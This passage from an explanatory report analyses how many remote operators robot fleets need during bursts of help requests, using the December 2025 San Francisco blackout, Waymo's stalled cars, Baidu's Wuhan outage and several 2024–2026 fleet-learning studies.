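mean wait = half the longest wait

These formulas are exact when *n* is a multiple of *c*. Smart Customer Service's *Customer Arrival Patterns and How to Staff for Them* applies the same kind of calculation to 25 people who get off a shuttle bus to buy tickets. With four booths and three minutes per customer, the longest wait is 18 minutes, and a fifth booth cuts it to 12.

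A real burst would be somewhat worse, because about five of the eight operators would already be busy when it began and the other 60 robots would continue to make about one call a minute between them. The queue would take about 19 minutes to clear instead of 12, and a robot that called one minute after the burst would wait about 14 minutes.

Ranking is especially valuable in a burst. If four of the 40 robots are holding something dangerous and the software identifies them, all four get help immediately. In a random order, they would wait six minutes on average. But whatever caused the burst may also make the ranking unreliable. When the lights go out, for example, every room looks unfamiliar, so uncertainty rises in all the robots and the software can no longer use it to tell a robot holding a hot pan from one folding a towel.

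A burst of requests barely changes the monthly average wait. If each robot works eight hours a day, the fleet sends about 24,000 requests a month, and one burst of 40 raises the month's mean wait by only 0.6 seconds. To see how bursts affect its fleet, a company should look at the longest waits in its worst hour.

### Staffing for batches

In queueing theory, requests that arrive together are called a batch. *How to Staff When Customers Arrive in Batches* (Daw, Hampshire and Pender, 2025) shows that the number of staff has to grow in direct proportion to batch size. Otherwise, as batches get larger, almost every batch will arrive when too few people are free to handle it.

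A higher rate of requests requires fewer extra agents than a proportional increase in batch size. In an earlier version of the paper, Daw and colleagues estimated how many remote agents American cities would need if all their vehicles were driverless. People around Los Angeles drive about 2.1 times as many miles as people around Minneapolis, but Los Angeles would need only about 1.8 times as many agents. Doubling the size of every batch would exactly double the number of agents in either city.

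The reason is that batches make demand more variable. Suppose there are always enough operators, so nobody waits. If requests come in independent batches of *n* and the load is *a*, the number of busy operators has a mean of *a* and a variance of:

*a* × (*n* + 1) / 2

The home fleet has a load of 5, which means it keeps five operators busy on average, whether its requests come singly or in batches. The standard deviation of the number of busy operators is about 2.2 if requests come singly, 5.2 if they come in batches of ten, and 10.1 if they come in batches of 40.

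A common rule of thumb is to staff for the mean plus two standard deviations. That gives 10 operators for single requests, 16 for batches of ten and 26 for batches of 40. Twenty-six is too few to prevent waiting, since a batch of 40 needs 40 operators at once. Daw and colleagues offer this kind of approximation only as a guide to intuition, and warn that it may fail when requests are rare. They also show that a company will always hire too few operators if it treats batches as just a higher rate of single requests.

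Batches of requests can cause long waits even when operators have little to do. If a fleet's only requests came in one batch of 40 a day, eight operators would deal with them in 15 minutes, about 3 per cent of an eight-hour shift, yet 32 of the 40 robots would have to wait. A manager who looked only at how busy the operators were might cut their number.

In the paper's main example, unlike in a blackout, one car creates the whole batch: it expects difficulty and sends simulations of many possible futures to different agents. Daw and colleagues suggest that their results also apply to disasters and to rapid bursts. But their staffing formulas depend on how often batches arrive, which a company can't estimate well for an event that happens once in several years. For rare bursts, it is simpler to choose the longest acceptable wait and calculate how many operators that requires. To keep every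 robot's wait to three minutes in a burst of 40, the home fleet needs 20 operators.

### The San Francisco blackout

On December 20, 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop and can cross by themselves, but they sometimes ask a remote agent to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo (2026) told the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi services, that a car waits until an agent answers and that agents usually answer promptly.

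Some traffic lights were out by noon, but the cars had no notable trouble for several hours. At about 5 p.m. requests rose far above normal, agents took longer to answer, and some cars waited at dark junctions. At about 5:55 p.m. Waymo suspended its ride service and began parking its cars or calling them back to the depot.

Waymo added in a blog post, *Autonomously navigating the real world*, that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. It blamed the backlog on a "concentrated spike" in confirmation requests. Waymo had introduced these requests as a precaution when it first deployed its cars, and said they had worked well in smaller outages. A precaution that was sensible for each car became a hazard when hundreds of cars requested confirmation at once.

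The total number of crossings does not explain the backlog. The 7,000 crossings averaged about 11 a minute over the 11 hours from noon. Even if each had needed a minute of an agent's time, they would have kept only about 11 agents busy, and two months later Waymo reported about 70 on duty across its fleet. The requests may have come in bursts, taken much longer than a minute each, or come largely from cars that were stuck rather than crossing. The software may also have managed the queue badly. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith speculated that poor queue management could make delays compound beyond what a staff shortage alone would cause. Waymo has not published the number of requests or how long they waited, so outsiders can't tell which explanation is right.

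*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) gives the city's account on behalf of its transport, emergency, fire and police departments. Between about 3 and 8 p.m., emergency dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for first responders. The calls totalled two hours and 36 minutes, most of it on hold, and one dispatcher was on the line for 53 minutes. The dispatchers were already under pressure because the city received about 40 per cent more emergency calls than on an average day.

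A stopped Waymo car blocked an ambulance that the city had dispatched at 5:14 p.m. Staff called the hotline at 5:28 and called again at 5:55 to ask when a Waymo team would arrive. The ambulance reached its destination 40 minutes late. Another car blocked a fire crew on its way to a burning building, and the dispatcher who called Waymo about it was still on hold ten minutes later. At the substation, firefighters had to move a Waymo car to make room for other crews.

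The city counted 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of them, Waymo cars blocked public transport, in one case for 41 minutes. The true number is probably higher, because staff put running their services ahead of writing reports.

Most reports came between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended its service. New rides had stopped, but the cars already out still had to get past dark junctions or find somewhere to park. According to Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages*, the mayor phoned one of Waymo's chief executives and asked for the cars to be taken off the road immediately.

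The hotline had also failed in June 2025, when dispatchers spent 38 minutes on five calls during another emergency without getting an effective response. Waymo dealt with the problem only after the mayor sent a text message.

### How many cars stalled

In its filing, Waymo counted 1,593 stops during the blackout. Only 829 Waymo cars operated in the affected area at any time between noon and 11 p.m., so they averaged about 1.9 of these stops each. Several accounts, including KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) and a summary by the county's transportation authority, SFCTA, misread the filing and say that more than 1,500 cars stalled.

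The regulator defines these as stops of at least 120 seconds in which the car can't proceed without outside help. Waymo says some were unrelated to dark traffic lights, and that it can't always tell whether a car needed the help it got. The number of cars that stalled because of the blackout is therefore unknown, but it can't be more than 829.

In over 96 per cent of the stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. A spokesperson told KQED that Waymo's roadside staff or tow trucks had retrieved 62 cars and first responders had moved two, but the city's records show at least four incidents in which first responders moved a car.

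The 96 per cent figure doesn't show that most stops were short, because it counts a car that blocked a junction for 50 minutes and then drove away the same as one that waited for two minutes. The city asked for the length and location of each stop, but Waymo treats these details as confidential. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that, at a meeting with the regulator on January 9, Waymo spoke only of a "small number of instances" in which its cars had obstructed first responders. Waymo published the total number of stops three weeks later.

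### What Waymo changed and what the city wanted

Waymo's most important change was to make its cars need help less often. Staff can now send the fleet a single message that a region has lost power, which can replace hundreds of separate answers. Cars in that region then make fewer requests for confirmation when crossing junctions where the traffic lights are out.

Waymo also set up an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. On December 20, nearly an hour passed between the surge and the suspension of service, so an earlier warning could have helped. At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo's representatives apologised and said the company had improved its staffing for major incidents, but would not say how many people it had added. SFCTA reports that Waymo also described a new triage system for operational problems and more training for hotline staff.

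Waymo argued in its filing that the blackout raised no safety issues that needed new rules. The city disagreed and asked regulators to require every company with driverless cars to:

- write an emergency plan suited to the size of its fleet and based on how its cars have performed in real emergencies
- consult the affected public agencies on drafts of the plan
- give local authorities the number, length and location of stops when they ask
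- test the plan with public agencies in tabletop exercises and, on request, on the road
- update the plan when the fleet or its service area grows

The city's fire and emergency departments also wanted their "avoid the area" messages to go directly into Waymo's software. Waymo's representative could not commit to this at the hearing. A California law required companies to have, by July 1, 2026, a phone line on which first responders can reach a person within 30 seconds. The law does not limit how long a car may wait for an agent.

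### Other mass stoppages in 2026

On the evening of March 31, 2026, at least 100 robotaxis from Baidu's Apollo Go service stopped in Wuhan, China, many in the middle of the road. Reuters (2026) reported that police blamed a "system failure". Wang (2026), in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*, described a passenger whose 20-minute trip took nearly two hours. His car stopped on an elevated ring road, and customer service did not answer. About 30 minutes later, the car played a recorded message about a "network issue". Nobody was injured, although videos appeared to show that other vehicles had hit some of the stopped cars.

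Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, told Wang that the most likely cause was a broken connection between the cars and the company's central system. If so, extra remote staff would not have helped, because they could not have connected to the cars. Analysts quoted in TechNode's *Apollo Go robotaxi glitch in China's Wuhan triggers major traffic delays* (2026) suggested that the cars had carried out a "safe stop" whose designers may not have considered what would happen if many cars stopped together. Although traffic can get around one car stopped in a lane, a hundred stopped cars can block the roads in part of a city.

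Baidu had still not explained the cause four weeks later, when The Star's *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* (2026) reported that the authorities had stopped issuing new permits. Some cities have since resumed issuing them, according to AutoTechInsight's *Mainland China resumes issuing robo-taxi permits after safety review*.

On July 4, 2026, dozens of Waymo cars got stuck in traffic in San Francisco after a fireworks display. Some ran out of power and had to be towed, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026). Unlike the earlier blackout, the display was scheduled, so Waymo could have planned for the crowds.

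When heavy rain flooded streets on November 18, Waymo acted earlier. It said it had tracked the storm and reduced its fleet beforehand, and it paused its Bay Area service at around 11 a.m. One car still blocked a flooded junction and another broke down (The Machine Record, *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*, 2026). This looks much better than the blackout, but floods and power cuts cause different problems, so the comparison can't show how much acting early helped.

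### Ways to handle a surge

The table shows how several remedies would affect the burst of requests from 40 home robots. As before, each request takes three minutes unless stated otherwise, and all eight operators are free when the burst begins.

| Remedy | Mean wait | Longest wait |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 minutes | 12 minutes |
| 12 reserve operators join after six minutes | 4.5 minutes | 9 minutes |
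| Operators handle similar requests one after another, saving a minute on each | 4 minutes | 8 minutes |
| One answer, ready after three minutes, settles 30 of the requests | 2.5 minutes | 3 minutes |
| 20 operators on duty from the start | 1.5 minutes | 3 minutes |
| The company updates only 25 robots at first, so ten call instead of 40 | 0.6 minutes | 3 minutes |

Reserve operators help less than you would expect from their number because the burst of requests is half over when they arrive. If they took ten minutes to log on, they would cut the longest wait by only two minutes. They are more useful in a long emergency such as the San Francisco blackout, where the surge in requests began about five hours after the outage started.

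Grouping similar requests saves time because the operator doesn't have to work out a new kind of problem for each robot. It also helps the company notice when requests share a cause. For cars, the order within a group matters too. Smith points out that some of the stalled Waymo cars were blocking others, so agents might have needed to free particular cars first. The same can happen to robots in a warehouse aisle, but not to robots in separate homes.

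Sending one answer to many robots costs far less than adding staff. In the example, it replaces 90 minutes of operators' work with three minutes, and the other seven operators can start on the requests that need individual attention. It works only if the robots have the same problem and the software can identify which ones do.

Giving robots fewer new tasks shortens the wait for robots that might call later, but not for the 40 that have already called. If the other 60 robots finish their current tasks and start nothing new, the queue clears in about 12 minutes instead of 19. Pausing new tasks is easier in a home than on a road, because a robot with no chores can stay on its charger, while a car with no passengers still has to park.

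Updating a few robots at a time prevents a burst of requests, but only for problems that the company introduces. Companies can sometimes spread out other work too. Daw and colleagues applied their batch model to Covid-19 contact tracing in New York City and found that the service might have run better if the health authorities' data had reached the tracers in a different pattern.

### When the shared answer is wrong

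A mistake in a shared answer also affects every robot that receives it. Suppose operators get one answer in 100 wrong. If they answer 30 robots separately, there is about a 26 per cent chance that at least one robot gets a wrong answer, but almost no chance that all 30 do. With one shared answer, there is a 1 per cent chance that all 30 robots make the same mistake. The average number of wrong answers is 0.3 in both cases, but 30 simultaneous accidents could overwhelm the operators and the emergency services.

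The company can use some of the time it saves to check the answer. A second operator's check would take only three more minutes, and if the two made mistakes independently, both would be wrong only once in 10,000 times. But they might misunderstand the problem in the same way, so the company could also send the answer to two or three robots first, watch them for a minute, and then send it to the rest.

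It is also safer to send many robots a fact than an order. Waymo tells its cars that an area has lost power, and each car still checks the junction for traffic and pedestrians. An order to drive on would be more dangerous, because it could be wrong at some junctions. Likewise, a company could tell its home robots that a new kind of cupboard handle turns to the left, but should leave each robot to check whether a child's fingers are in the way.

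### A power cut at home

After the power failed in San Francisco, Waymo's cars could still send requests. A home robot may not be able to, because a power cut also switches off the household's router. Unless the robots have a mobile connection and the local masts still work, operators will see robots disconnect rather than receive a surge of requests. Smith similarly points out that the cars could not have received any remote help if the blackout had taken down every wireless network.

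A message about the blackout can't reach a disconnected robot either, so the company has to put the instructions on the robot in advance. For example, if the lights and the connection fail together, the robot could move to a safe spot clear of doorways and stop. It has to do this before its battery runs low, since its charger has no power.

Requests may surge when power returns after an outage and many robots reconnect within a few minutes. Robots that have stopped safely can wait, so the company should let robots reporting a hazard call first and restart the others' chores in stages. A general instruction such as "stay parked until the lights are on" also protects residents' privacy, because operators can give it without looking into their homes.

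Home robots have some advantages over cars. They don't block streets, so one robot's delay rarely causes another's. If a company's customers live in many cities, a local power cut will affect only a small part of its fleet, although a bad update can still affect every robot. If all the company's operators work in one building, a power cut there could also leave the whole fleet without help.

Residents may also need help at the same time as their robots. In San Francisco, the surge slowed responses to both the cars and callers on the emergency hotline. A resident who calls may be trapped behind a stopped robot or worried about what it is holding. The company should have separate staff for these calls, and the robot's brake release should work without power or a connection.

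## Does learning reduce the need for help as fleets grow?

In fleet learning, the help given to one robot trains the policy that all the robots share, so helping a robot in one kitchen can improve the robots in other kitchens too. If requests per robot fall fast enough as a result, today's operators could look after a much larger fleet.

### How fast requests would have to fall

The 100 home robots each send one request an hour, which gives a load of 5. If the company triples the fleet while learning halves the requests per robot, the 300 robots send 150 requests an hour and the load rises by half, to 7.5. The table shows how many operators the Erlang model requires for a mean wait of about 10 seconds.

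| Robots | Requests per robot per hour | Load | Operators needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 5 | 8 |
| 300 | 1 | 15 | 19 |
| 300 | 0.5 | 7.5 | 11 |
| 300 | 0.33 | 5 | 8 |

With learning, the company needs eight fewer operators here, but it still has to hire three. If it kept only the original eight, the mean wait would rise from 10 seconds to nearly five minutes, or to about two minutes in the version of the model with a fixed number of robots. To avoid hiring anyone, it would need requests per robot to fall by two-thirds. A fleet that grows by 10 per cent a month roughly triples in a year, so its requests per robot would have to fall by about 9 per cent a month.

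### How Sirius-Fleet adapts its thresholds

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Task Interactive Robot Fleet Learning with Visual World Models*, built a system called Sirius-Fleet that was meant to need less help as it learned. It relies on a visual world model, a network that predicts how the scene in front of the robot's cameras will change. The system works in rounds:

1. The world model turns recent camera pictures into lists of numbers and predicts these lists for the next 20 steps. It makes 20 such predictions, since more than one future is possible.
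2. A failure predictor estimates from these futures whether the robot is heading for trouble. Its examples of trouble are the moments just before people took over in the previous round.
3. A second predictor measures how unfamiliar the futures are. It sorts past data into clusters and calculates the distance to the nearest cluster's centre.
4. If either predictor detects a problem, the system alerts a person, who watches the robot and decides whether to take control.
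5. After each round, the researchers retrain the policy and the failure predictor and recalculate the clusters. The world model stays the same.

The threshold for unfamiliarity depends on how well the robot has been doing at each task. It is a percentile of the distances in past data:

θ = 95.2 − 17.7 × e^(−3.2*x*)

*x* is the share of steps that the robot did without a person. (Liu and colleagues print the human share instead, but that would make the threshold stricter as robots improved, the opposite of what they describe.) When the robot does half the steps alone, the threshold is at the 91.6th percentile, so 8.4 per cent of the past data would trigger an alert. When it does 80 per cent alone, 6.2 per cent would. Moving the threshold alone therefore cuts alerts on the same data by about a quarter.

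The researchers tested the system over three rounds, on 12 kinds of simulated kitchen task and 10 real tasks such as putting a mug on an oven tray. A person watched everything in the first round.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, success without help | 27.2% | 35.6% | 40.3% |
| Simulation, success with help | – | 94.8% | 95.8% |
| Simulation, steps involving a person | 100% | about 47% | about 38% |
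| Real tasks, success without help | 25.0% | 52.5% | 71.5% |
| Real tasks, success with help | – | 92.5% | 96.3% |
| Real tasks, steps involving a person | 100% | about 37% | about 24% |

Liu and colleagues don't report the number of requests. The shares of steps involving a person are estimates calculated from their version of the return on human effort, which is success with help divided by 1 plus the human share.

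The need for help clearly fell, but it was still high at the end. If a person is involved in 24 per cent of steps, one operator can serve at most about four robots working continuously. The system also suits only slow tasks in which an operator can easily correct a mistake. Only five people acted as operators.

### Fewer failures or a laxer threshold?

A company can always cut requests by making its robots call for help less readily, so the number of requests can be misleading. Suppose again that the 100 home robots attempt 1,000 tasks an hour and that 60 of those tasks would fail without help. The original threshold catches 90 per cent of failures and raises a false alarm in 5 per cent of the other tasks. A threshold that triggers fewer requests catches 60 per cent of failures, with false alarms in 1.5 per cent of the other tasks.

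| | Failures without help | Requests per hour | Failures nobody is called for |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 60 | 101 | 6 |
| Better policy, same threshold | 30 | 76 | 3 |
| Same policy, laxer threshold | 60 | 50 | 24 |
| Better policy, laxer threshold | 30 | 33 | 12 |

The laxer threshold halves requests, twice the reduction from the better policy, but four times as many robots fail without help. In the last row, requests have fallen by two-thirds and the policy has improved, but more robots fail without help than at the start.

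Companies still have a good reason to adapt thresholds, because even robots that never failed would send 50 false alarms an hour with the original threshold. But a company that relaxes its threshold has to check which problems its robots now miss.

One way to check whether the policy itself has improved is to run each new version without help on the same tasks, in a test kitchen where failures do no harm. In the real tasks, Sirius-Fleet's failures without help fell by 40 per cent between the second and third rounds, and the share of steps involving a person fell by about 35 per cent. Most of the drop in help therefore seems to reflect a better policy. In simulation, failures fell by only 7 per cent while the human share fell by about 19 per cent, so something else contributed. The success rate with help didn't drop, which suggests that the alerts had become more accurate or the rescues shorter,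 rather than that the system was missing more failures.

The other check is to have a person watch some runs from start to finish and compare their judgement with the alerts. Liu and colleagues did this for five simulated tasks. The alerts matched 99 per cent of the person's interventions when the robot set up a coffee mug, but only 45 per cent when it turned off a tap. To detect a rise in missed failures from 6 to 24 per 1,000 tasks in a home fleet, operators would have to watch about 700 tasks under each threshold, which would take 70 hours per threshold at six minutes a task.

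### What 96 robots learned from one another

Learning from corrections requires people to watch the robots and take over. Zhai and colleagues, who had two operators looking after twelve robots, consider this labour a central bottleneck when a company repeatedly retrains its policy. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (October 2026) describes a way to use corrections only at the beginning.

Up to 96 two-armed robots practised five tasks, including folding T-shirts and packing a phone and its accessories into a box. All the robots on a task shared one policy. The researchers first trained it on demonstrations, then on people's corrections.

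From these corrections, they kept only one-second stretches that a person controlled throughout, and only from runs that succeeded. They discarded the start of each takeover, when people tend to hesitate or move abruptly. In each training update, they also ignored the examples that the policy fitted worst. This removes some poor demonstrations, but it could also remove the right response to a rare situation.

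In the last stage, people stopped correcting the robots, which learned from their own successful runs. When a robot failed, software took up to three seconds recorded just before the failure and searched all the robots' successful runs for the ten closest matches. The policy then trained more often on those matches. With 16 robots packing phones, the success rate was 86.7 per cent with this search and 64.2 per cent without it.

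The researchers tested each policy 120 times, on two robots that had not supplied any training data. The last column shows how often six human teleoperators succeeded at the same tasks.

| Task | Robots in last stage | After demonstrations | After corrections | After last stage | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arranging flowers | 16 | 35.8% | 98.3% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Folding clothes | 16 | 65.0% | 85.8% | 98.3% | 82.5% |
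| Charging a phone | 16 | 15.8% | 60.0% | 97.5% | 71.7% |
| Assembling a stool | 32 | 63.3% | 81.7% | 93.3% | 83.3% |
| Packing a phone | 96 | 1.7% | 79.2% | 98.3% | 75.0% |

Adding robots did not always help when the policy learned from corrections. Success at charging a phone was the same with eight robots as with four, and success at packing a phone barely improved between eight robots and 16. At stool assembly, success fell from 80.0 per cent with eight robots to 63.3 per cent with 16, possibly because people could not watch and correct so many robots properly. But in the last stage, success at packing a phone kept rising with fleet size, from 50.8 per cent with four robots to 98.3 per cent with 96. Fleets of four and eight robots still ended below the 79.2 per cent they started from, so a small company might not benefit at all.

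If every failure at packing a phone led to one request for help of the same length, the last stage would let the same operators serve about 12 times as many robots. That figure is uncertain because it is based on two failures in 120 attempts. The true failure rate could be nearly 6 per cent, which would reduce the factor to about 3.5.

Other human work did not shrink as the policy improved, because operators still had to judge whether each attempt had succeeded and then reset the scene. During the day-long run, the 96 robots together completed about 24 attempts a minute.

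Better policies don't prevent flat batteries or broken network links either. The 96 robots had 30 such incidents in about 660 robot-hours. At that rate, 300 robots would have about 14 an hour, and some of these would need a person on site.

### Learning during the working day

Two other systems from 2026 update the policy while the robots work. In the first, *SOP* (Pan, Feng and colleagues, 2026), ten robots stocked shelves, folded laundry and assembled boxes. People took over when a robot was about to fail, and new versions of the policy usually reached the robots within seconds or tens of seconds. After three hours, the robots succeeded in 94 to 98 per cent of attempts, depending on the task.

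Help given on the job was much better training data than extra demonstrations. For a policy trained on half the usual data, 80 more hours of demonstrations raised the success rate from 57.6 to 61.2 per cent, while three hours of learning on the job raised it from 57.1 to 80.0 per cent.

Pan and colleagues also compared fleets of one, two and four robots. Four robots reached 80 per cent success in 72 minutes, while a single robot took 174 minutes. However, the four robots used 4.8 robot-hours in total, compared with 2.9 for the single robot. Pan and colleagues report success rates and speed, but not how often people stepped in. If each robot-hour needed the same amount of supervision, the larger fleet used more human time to reach the same level.

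The second system also learns from the robots' failures. *Learning while Deploying* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) used 16 robots on eight tasks, four in grocery stocking and four lasting several minutes, such as making tea. A critic network learned which actions tended to lead to success, and the policy learned to choose those actions more often. After four hours, the average score was 0.95, compared with 0.76 for a policy trained only on demonstrations and 0.85 for one that also imitated successful runs and corrections.

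These scores make the robots look more independent than they were. On the longer tasks, a robot earned a full point for each step it did well and half a point if it needed a second try. The average was 0.91 points per step, so a robot lost about half a point per run on a six-step task, the same as if it had completely failed one step in every second run. A home robot that failed that often would still need a good deal of help.

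The robot maker AgiBot took part in all three 2026 studies, and the robots repeated a small set of tasks. The results show that shared learning can sharply reduce failures at a fixed job within a day. They are weaker evidence about a home fleet whose work changes every month.

### New homes and new chores

A company whose robots become reliable at washing dishes will probably have them cook too. It will also sell them to households with different kitchens. Wang and colleagues themselves point out that robots in use keep meeting objects, tasks and rare failures that their training did not cover.

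Suppose that after the fleet triples, the 100 original robots send half as many requests as before, but the 200 in new homes still send one an hour each. Together they send 250 requests an hour, so the load is 12.5 instead of the expected 7.5. If the company took its average only from the older homes, it would hire far too few operators.

Defenders of fleet learning can reply that new robots don't start from nothing, because they run a policy learned from all the others. The 96-robot study supports this to some extent, since its policies worked on two robots that had contributed no data. But those two were the same model as the others and did the same tasks, so the test doesn't show how well a policy transfers to an unfamiliar kitchen. The company can also control how fast it expands, by offering a new chore to a few households first and waiting until requests for help fall before offering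 it to the rest.

### Harder requests and less practice

Learning is likely to remove the common, easy problems first. Suppose half of the home fleet's requests take one minute and the other half take five, for an average of three. If learning eliminates all the one-minute requests, the number of requests halves, but the load falls only from 5 to about 4.2. If the fleet then triples, the load is 12.5, not the 7.5 it would be if the load had also halved. A company therefore has to keep measuring service time as well as the number of requests.

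The best reply is that a large fleet meets rare problems more often. A robot that works eight hours a day would meet a problem that occurs once in 1,000 hours only about once every four months. A fleet of 300 working robots would meet it about every three hours, which could soon provide enough examples to learn from. However, the method in *Learning from Fleet Experience* can use those examples only if some robot has already succeeded in a similar situation. Otherwise an operator has to demonstrate what to do.

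As robots improve, each operator will also see any particular kind of problem less often, and may be slow or clumsy when it comes up. Operators need not get less practice overall, because a company that matches its staff to the load keeps them busy. Eight operators serving the original fleet take about 12 requests an hour each, and 11 operators serving the larger one take about 14.

Success depends heavily on the operator's skill. When the six teleoperators in the 96-robot study packed phones, the weakest succeeded in 5 of 20 attempts and the two best in 19. A company could have operators practise rare rescues in simulation during quiet periods, and send difficult requests to the most skilled. It would have to count the practice as working time, which would reduce the saving from learning.

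### When an update makes robots worse

A shared update can also make every robot worse. In the 96-robot study, the stool-assembly policy's success rate fell from 63.3 to 1.7 per cent after the researchers trained it on corrections from a single robot, perhaps because the policy had adapted too closely to that robot and its operator.

Trying a new version on a few robots first would catch a failure on that scale, but smaller faults take longer to find. Detecting a rise in failures from 1 to 2 per cent takes about 2,300 tasks on each version. Ten home robots doing ten tasks an hour each would need 23 hours to complete that many on the new version.

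This conflicts with the rapid updates that let robots learn within an afternoon. *SOP* publishes a new version every 25 training steps, and Wang and colleagues' system does so every 50. But less frequent updates may do little harm. When 16 robots learned to pack phones, they reached 86.7 per cent success with an update every 500 steps, compared with 75.0 per cent with one every 100 steps and 80.0 per cent with one every 1,500. Those runs lasted only seven or eight hours, so they don't show how much learning a company would lose by testing every update for a day.
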